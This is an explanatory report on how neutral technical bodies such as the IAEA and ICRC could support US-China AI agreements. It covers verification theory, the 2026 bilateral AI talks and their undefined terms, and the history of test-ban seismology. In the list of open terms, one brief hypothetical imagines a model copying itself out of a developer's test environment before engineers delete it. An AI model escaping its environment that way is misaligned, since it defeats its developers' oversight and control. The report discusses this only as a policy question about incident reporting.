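# Neutral technical intermediaries and AI agreements between the United States and China

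## What neutral technical intermediaries do

A neutral technical intermediary is a body that supplies two rivals with definitions, legal interpretation, technical findings or verification, and that neither rival controls. Verification means collecting and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have relied on such bodies mainly in arms control and the law of war.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in Geneva, protects and assists victims of armed conflict, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 give it rights such as visiting prisoners of war. The ICRC's statutes (2025) define it as a private association under Swiss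 law with a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. National academies of sciences are learned societies that governments often ask for technical advice. The American academy is private, but its 1863 charter from Congress requires it to advise the federal government.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Proposals for an AI counterpart to the older bodies predate this agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketched an International AI Agency that would monitor rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

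### Why rivals who want an agreement can fail to reach one

Differences in vocabulary make US-China talks on AI harder. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run talks on military AI with Chinese experts since 2019, and Brookings (2025) reported that the participants saw early on how much the lack of shared definitions limited them. Even ordinary words can cause difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern catastrophic accidents, cybersecurity or politically sensitive content, as Sheehan explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024).

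Autonomous weapons are one example of how differing definitions could affect a treaty. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by the American experts in those talks, uses the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator is able to override it. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the parallel list by the Chinese experts at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), repeats the Chinese government's position that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. To be unacceptable, a weapon must at least be lethal, run its whole mission without human involvement, have no means of being stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways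 that go beyond human predictions. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working abort switch is therefore an autonomous weapon by the American definition but falls outside the class that China would ban.

Governments that agree on the wording of a treaty can still disagree about the facts. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than results from a seismograph. A trusted technical body can reduce the doubt, but governments still have to decide how much to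 accept.

Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, and argues that research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Washington therefore has no comparable way to check a claim by Beijing that a model is safe.

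Secrecy is the obstacle with the best-developed theory. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both gain from a deal that leaves them in the same relative position as an arms race would, without the expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such deals are rare because inspections reveal too much. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but the paper argues that this cannot be enough, since a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

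In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In each round the first state can pay a cost $k$ for a chance $\lambda$ of acquiring new arms, and the watcher detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own intelligence is possible if and only if (in slightly simplified notation)

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

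$S$ is the total gain from having a deal, $W$ is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses, and $\delta$ is the weight it puts on the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the watcher can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating is exposed. In an invented example where $\lambda$ is 0.1, raising $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of exposure from 28% to 82%.

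Inspections help by raising $\tau$, but they can also improve the watcher's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some point, the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If no level of access both exposes cheating and leaves the inspected state secure, no deal is possible. An intermediary that told the watcher only whether the inspected state complied would raise $\tau$ without giving the watcher information it could exploit.

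It is uncertain whether anyone can build that for AI. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed under a limit would ask about chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic. Daley notes that the monitor could use the same data to work out how fast a country can mobilise its compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models) and which facilities do national-security work.

All of this assumes that both sides want a deal, and intermediaries do not supply that willingness. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals who would both benefit from cooperation also compete over its terms, and that enforcement doesn't matter until both are open to a bargain.

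### The services, and what they are not

The services that an intermediary can offer come to five, and each has a precedent:

- Shared definitions: American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in 2008, which, the National Academies record, led to an official glossary by five nuclear powers in 2015.
- Legal interpretation: the ICRC publishes commentaries on what the articles of the Geneva Conventions require.
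- Technical assessment: the Group of Scientific Experts, a body of seismologists, spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted.
- Verification: IAEA inspectors check states' accounts of their nuclear material.
- Convening: Brookings and Tsinghua CISS brought their experts together in neutral countries, with money from two foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

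The glossary and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks do not quite fit the definition, because each country supplied half of the people and no third party mediated. They are included here because neither government controlled the joint result. Their neutrality comes from equal representation of the two countries, whereas the ICRC is neutral because it is separate from both.

Other go-betweens work differently. A mediator with leverage, typically a powerful state, can promise aid or threaten penalties to move the parties. An arbitrator issues a ruling that the parties have promised in advance to obey. A technical intermediary has neither power: it reports, and governments decide what to do. (Usage in this field is loose. The compiler of USIP's *Peace Terms*, a glossary from the US Institute of Peace, found surprisingly few definitions on which people agreed.)

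States can also check each other using their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence sources, without the other side's help. Arms controllers call these sources national technical means, and relying on them has been the more common solution. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each superpower could monitor alone, and that the most successful limits between the world wars applied to the construction of capital ships, which spies could follow reliably. A neutral inspector becomes worthwhile when states cannot verify compliance on their own. Frontier AI may be such a case, since satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing.

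### Checking a claim to neutrality

Readers can assess an intermediary's neutrality by asking who appoints its staff, who funds it, who sets its mandate, who controls its data, and whether its findings have ever gone against each side.

The ICRC has an unusual rule that all members of its supreme governing body, the Assembly, must be Swiss, which excludes both Americans and Chinese. The Assembly has between 15 and 25 members, and an ICRC notice put the number at 17 from April 2026. Each side chose its own team for the nuclear glossary. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* lists ten Chinese members, eight of whom worked at two institutes, the China Academy of Engineering Physics and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The five Americans came from universities and IBM or had retired from national laboratories. Neither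 team was made up of outsiders, and the US Department of Energy funded the American academy's work.

The ICRC is vulnerable because it depends on government funding. According to its own figures, donors gave it about 1.76 billion Swiss francs in 2025, 84% of which came from governments and the European Commission. The United States is the largest donor. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the United States and other donors were reducing their support, and that the ICRC would cut 2,900 jobs and reduce its 2026 budget by nearly a fifth. An intermediary can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, and an AI body that depended on American or Chinese contributions would face the same risk. None of this is evidence that a donor has used its funding to influence the ICRC's legal opinions.

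The ICRC differs from the academies in where its mandate comes from. States wrote the ICRC's role into treaties that bind all sides in a war. The American academy gets its mandate from Congress, so it cannot be neutral between the United States and China by itself. It can make up for that only by working with a Chinese partner of similar standing.

Control of data has probably done the most damage. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections were international, but this did not reassure Iraq. For AI, Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability, under which the inspected party should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed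 on. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state.

A record of findings against each side is the hardest evidence of neutrality to fake, but a lopsided record may mean that one side behaved worse rather than that the intermediary was biased. A new AI body would have no record, so it would first have to earn trust on the other four counts.

Even a body that passes every test may hold strong views. The ICRC is neutral between the parties to a conflict but not about aims. It takes no position on who should win a war, yet its Director-General, Pierre Krähenbühl, used its annual report for 2025 to press states to uphold the basic rules of war and to invest in preventing and ending conflicts. An intermediary for frontier AI would presumably hold that some systems are too dangerous to release, and a government that disagreed would be tempted to call that bias.

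### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and officials speaking in a personal capacity, and Track 2 talks are for private experts only. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a US–Chinese dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of Track 1.5. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track 2 talks.

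Unofficial talks let people float ideas that no government has approved, and they can continue when official contact stops, but nobody present can commit a state. Specialists at the US Institute of Peace (USIP) therefore put much weight on "transfer", the briefings and memos by which ideas reach officials. Terminology can block transfer. The European Leadership Network's *Chinese Translations of Nuclear Failsafe* (2025) argues that talks on nuclear fail-safe measures need a standard Chinese translation of "failsafe" before they can move from Track 2 (unofficial) towards Track 1 (official).

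### The commitments in question

Four kinds of frontier AI commitment are in question between the United States and China, and they ask very different things of an intermediary.

An agreement to notify each other of incidents is the lightest kind. It requires little inspection, but the two countries must agree on what counts as an incident. In November 2026 EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described a planned line for warnings about serious incidents with either country's models. The American experts at Brookings use "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition and proposed one close to the American, but included the case of terrorists learning from AI how to build biological or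 nuclear weapons. Americans would normally call that misuse. If it happened, one side might expect a warning that the other saw no reason to give.

Belfield envisages companies first sharing the results of their own safety tests before releasing a model, and independent bodies later running the tests themselves. The testers would need access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with access could copy. Between rivals like the United States and China, the main question would therefore be who controls the data.

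Limits on training would need the most elaborate institutions. Daley's test case is an agreement to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed secretariat (a permanent professional staff) would check the declarations against chip records. In 2024, Belfield treated 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or FLOP, as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Any such threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation.

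A full pause, the strictest limit on training, is harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that states may refuse to hold back if they cannot trust others to do the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the task gets harder with time because, as compute grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's worked example, a pause holds for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest how much a cheap and trusted monitor might prolong a pause. Many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them, but inspection raises the problem of secrets again.

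According to the American glossary, human control of weapons requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have the training and a tested weapon to keep effective control. The Chinese experts say that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, and take it to mean that a human confirms critical steps such as verifying the target and launching the strike. An inspector examining the weapon from outside could hardly tell whether its software waits for that confirmation, so legal interpretation is more useful here than measurement.

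## The US–China AI talks of 2026 and what they left undefined

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, and no second session followed under President Biden.

The two delegations were mismatched. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on the technical side of AI governance. The science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator took supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which included senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies.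 Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on the export of AI chips. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The United States did not endorse that, and seemed wary even of words like "rules" and "standards". Still, both governments called the meeting constructive and signalled interest in continuing, so the Geneva meeting alone probably does not explain why the talks stalled. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in the dialogue, and chip controls dominated the two countries' dealings on AI.

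The Biden period did leave one shared commitment. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need "to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. The commitment leaves open how much of the work leading up to that decision a machine may do. A president who orders a strike because an AI system has reported incoming missiles is in control in one sense, but may only be confirming the system's judgement.

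### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

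By July officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's return visit. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent said they dealt with both trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the exchange within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, so AI was one item in a negotiation that also covered tariffs.

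This arrangement put different people in charge than in 2024. Its advantage was that the trade channel already worked, whereas the Geneva channel had lapsed. Its drawback is that either government can hold up a safety measure to win a concession on something else.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the planned arrangements included an emergency hotline, and that the aim was a common understanding of major risks, such as agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) getting out of control.

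Trump played down the prospects on 24 September, the day of the summit, saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as reported in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day do not fully support Trump's account of China's position. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other, and should act together to prevent misuse of the technology and keep humans in control of it. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

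### Two texts of one agreement

After the summit, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese account, which appeared in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists eight outcomes, and AI is the seventh.

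| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (人工智能) |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "dialogue" (对话) in November 2026 |
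| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" (人工智能事件) |

The most visible difference is the name. The White House uses "superintelligence" (SI) as a replacement for "AI", which Trump adopted because he said "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term without changing the legal definition. Researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In that sense, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover only the most extreme systems, while one for "AI incidents" could cover a faulty chatbot.

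For now, the two texts probably describe the same technology. The mismatch would matter more in a binding agreement, because officials who had never met the negotiators would have to work out its scope from the wording. It would also matter if a later administration went back to the ordinary meaning. The Chinese government has shown no sign of adopting the American term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

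The American and Chinese texts also word the date of the promised exchange differently. The American text has "by November", which in English could include November itself, while the Chinese government's text has "in November". Sputnik translated the American phrase into Chinese as "before November" (11月前). Nobody disputed the date in public, but the same ambiguity in a treaty deadline could cause serious problems.

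Neither passage gives a third party any role, and neither connects the incident channel with the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed to sign soon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement gave few details of the memorandum. It is unclear which of the two channels a government would use if a military AI system caused an incident.

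### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent set out what the administration expected from the leaders' next meeting. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also confirmed the plan for a direct line to warn of serious incidents.

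Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a specific definition. It is unclear whether he meant a definition of superintelligence or of the guardrails, and the report does not specify what either would consist of.

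The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and says that AI must always remain under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The White House had announced two months earlier that both leaders would use the new term, but only Trump uses it in the readout.

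It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Xinhua's readout of 19 November reported no separate session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) again gave November as the date set for the next dialogue, but it may only have repeated the September announcement.

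The answer also depends on whether one reads the American or the Chinese text from September. The Korea Times thought that the "exchange" in the American text probably meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the conversation in Shenzhen fulfilled the promise. The Chinese text speaks of the next "dialogue", which suggests a meeting of the new body. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

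Chips remained a source of conflict throughout. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the leaders met. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This makes any agreement on compute harder, because a Chinese company that declared how much computing power it used would also show Washington how well the export controls were working, and perhaps where to tighten them.

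### What people want from the talks

Bessent's programme is narrow. Comparing test methods and warning each other of accidents would not stop any company from building or releasing a model. Others in the administration want to keep the programme narrow. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios's objection would plainly apply to an international agency with powers over American companies, but it might not apply to a small technical body answering only to the two governments, since he said that he supported dialogue itself.

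Some want the talks to cover developers' obligations. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's position also concerns testing before release, but it treats tests as a practice to share, while Abiri's proposal would make passing them a requirement. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a pass, and the two governments would need a common standard or a judge whom both accepted.

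A third group doubts that the United States should concede much. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* advised against agreements that trade lasting American advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. The warning concerned the whole summit, but it applies to AI if one believes, as Trump says he does, that the United States is well ahead. Rules that slow both countries equally could then hurt the United States more than China. This argument is weak against an alert line, which slows neither country, but stronger against shared testing, because a detailed account of how an American company finds dangerous capabilities might also help a Chinese company develop them.

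Asia Times reported in 2026 that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

The most detailed Chinese agenda appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that the September talks had very little time and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggests that they start by agreeing on how to classify and grade risks, including what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control.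 It argues that no further coordination is possible without this agreement.

Rules for reporting incidents would come next, covering which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The article also argues that more countries should have a voice, the kind of widening Kratsios warned against. The article is commentary, and the Chinese government has not adopted it as a negotiating position.

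There is also an argument for exchanging reports before settling the definitions. Yuyuan Tantian itself observes that without reports there will be no collection of cases from which to learn how risks develop. Officials might write a better definition of an incident if they first exchanged a few dozen reports. They could avoid choosing which comes first by adopting a provisional definition and setting a date to revise it.

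### The terms still open

At least six matters remain undefined in the two governments' public statements:

- A reportable incident: the American fact sheet does not explain what would count, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would tell the other. Imagine that a model copies itself out of a developer's test environment and engineers delete the copy within an hour. Yuyuan Tantian's article treats an escape as something that both governments need to know about at once. Under the earlier American proposal, which covered threats to national security, an official could reasonably decide that this escape did not qualify.
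- A serious threat: Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents but has given no scale. A model that turns out during testing to be able to shut down a power grid has harmed nobody. It is serious if the two governments count the damage that a model could do, and trivial if they count only the damage it has done.
- Minimum guardrails: these might be voluntary tests by companies, legal duties before release, or a ban on some uses. The phrase does not even settle whether the guardrails would bind governments, companies or both.
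- A major military action: the 2024 statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons. If the two countries extended it to other major actions, they would have to decide whether to include, for example, a cyberattack on a port or the sinking of an unmanned ship.
- Human involvement: Xi speaks of "human control" and Bessent of "human judgment". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen might satisfy the first phrase and fail the second. The American and Chinese expert glossaries already differ on what human control of a weapon requires.
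- The staff of the channel: according to EconoTimes, public statements do not explain who would run it or what would happen after an alert.

The last of these may be the hardest to settle in a written agreement, because it depends on what each government can do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that divided bureaucracies can waste a moment of political will. Unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, weigh economic against security interests and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse because senior American officials change with each new administration. Trade officials have run the talks so far, and if one of them received an alert, they would still have to find someone able to judge whether the model was dangerous.

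## The seismologists who designed test-ban verification, 1976–1996

In September 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents before anyone had defined an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union did the reverse in 1958, sending scientists to Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests before diplomats negotiated one. The scientists agreed on a plan in seven weeks. Less than five months later, the United States argued that the plan would work much less well than the scientists had promised. A second group of seismologists worked on the problem from 1976 to 1996, and the monitoring system that grew out of their work is now run from Vienna.

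### The Conference of Experts, 1958

The two governments disagreed about the purpose of the 1958 meeting. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was coming and that the experts were a formality. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The United States sent physicists and seismologists, with three junior observers from the State Department. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat.

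The experts considered tests in the air or the sea easy to detect, because they would produce sound waves and radioactive debris. Only seismic waves could reveal a deeply buried explosion, and scientists had data from just one such explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The experts accepted a single method for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so its first wave should lift the ground at every distant station, whereas the first wave from an earthquake should make the ground drop at some stations. The Western experts pointed out that anyone could reverse a station's readings by switching a few wires, so they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

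The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, a number the Soviets would not accept. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, plus ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and the conference recommended a system based on his proposal.

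Somebody would have to inspect the other 10% on the ground. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Each estimate suited its government. Moscow wanted few doubtful events because it expected inspectors to spy, while Washington feared that a closed society could test in secret. Both sides may still have reached their figures in good faith, since the record of one explosion could hardly rule out either. The conference also failed to settle how inspections would be ordered. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission, in which every member had a veto, to decide each case.

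American tests in Nevada that October worsened the disagreement. In January 1959 the chief US negotiator told Tsarapkin that the network's 90% threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like 5-kiloton explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. The Soviets refused to consider the new data, saying the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified at Geneva. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A joint working group met late in 1959 to examine these claims but could not agree on a statement, and the Soviet, British and American delegations each attached an annex with their own views.

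Romney's estimate turned out to be badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. One source of error was the conversion from seismic magnitude $m$ to explosive yield $Y$, in kilotons. American experts were apparently using

$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

In 1960 the American and Soviet governments were both willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula is about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave $m = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y$ for the Nevada test site and $m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$ for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits the signal better. Magnitude 4.75 therefore meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the same limit would have let the United States test bombs four times as large as the Soviet Union could.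 An AI agreement that capped training compute in FLOP could have the same flaw if one country's developers got more capability out of each operation.

Richards and Zavales think that test-ban debates kept going wrong because governments asked technical experts to settle the political question of how much doubt to accept. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. That was too late to include underground tests in the 1963 treaty.

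### A standing group

Governments kept sending experts to occasional meetings in Geneva. After one in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. Console (2025), an Italian member of the group that was eventually formed, reports in the history *The GSE Story* that they wanted a continuous process with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the negotiating forum now called the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

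The forum asked the group to specify an international system of stations, communication links and data centres for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. The group would not negotiate a treaty, decide how much doubt was acceptable, or judge whether a country had tested.

Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country at the first session, but the Soviet Union and its other allies joined within a year. China arrived later. The Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984) lists it as an observer, and by 1991 it was taking part as an ordinary member.

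Individual experts or informal teams wrote papers, and Ringdal combined them into reports that everyone had to approve. The 1984 report drew on more than 200 national papers. All members agreed to its main text and technical instructions, while some appendices summarised national studies and reflected only the views of the countries concerned. A delegation could therefore record its own findings without blocking the common text. In 1959 the common text had been reduced to a record of the proceedings and a few recommendations.

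### Measurements first, waveforms later

The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements that an analyst takes from a station's recording, such as a signal's arrival time, main frequency and amplitude. Each station would report these routinely, typically for ten or more signals a day. Level II was mainly the recording itself, known as the waveform, which countries would supply only on request, for events of particular interest.

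The group started with Level I partly for practical reasons. In 1978 analysts measured the recordings by eye and sent the results by telex, at about 80 bits a second, over the network that weather services used. Waveforms were many orders of magnitude larger than these results. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, explain in their history of it, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, that the group was planning a system that countries could set up at short notice with the technology they had.

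Level I was probably also easier for a secretive government to accept, because each country analysed its own recordings and handed over the results. Waveforms let foreign scientists redo the analysis and see how sensitive the station was. But Level I required everyone to trust the sender's reading, which Western experts had objected to in 1958. Under the 1984 plan, even a request for waveforms had to come from a government-authorised facility and pass through an international centre.

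In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms, the same summer that private American scientists set up seismic stations near its test site in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues write of a "new atmosphere" in the group after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. But communications were also improving, and by 1991 the group was moving about 3 megabytes a day over satellite links, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was political and how much technical.

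### Three global tests

The group tested its designs on real data, mostly from earthquakes. In the first test, in 1984, countries sent Level I measurements to experimental data centres, mainly over the weather network. The first two tests used up to four of these centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, so each superpower had one and could compare its results with those of the other centres. In 1987 the group agreed to hold a larger test that would include waveforms.

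The main phase of that second test collected 42 days of data between April and June 1991. According to the Group of Scientific Experts' *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991), 34 countries took part with 60 stations. They sent the centres about 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 waveform segments. A satellite link between Moscow and Washington began working a week into the test.

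The waveforms considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth, which matter because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill to plant a bomb. But roughly 20% of the detections arrived late, and the centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had appeared in the results of all four centres. Duplicate centres protected each side against manipulation by the other, but somebody had to reconcile their conflicting results every day.

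In its 1991 report, the group admitted that after fifteen years it had not yet addressed how to use its data to tell explosions from earthquakes, although its members called the subject crucial. That issue had wrecked the talks after 1958, and the group had made progress partly by leaving it to governments.

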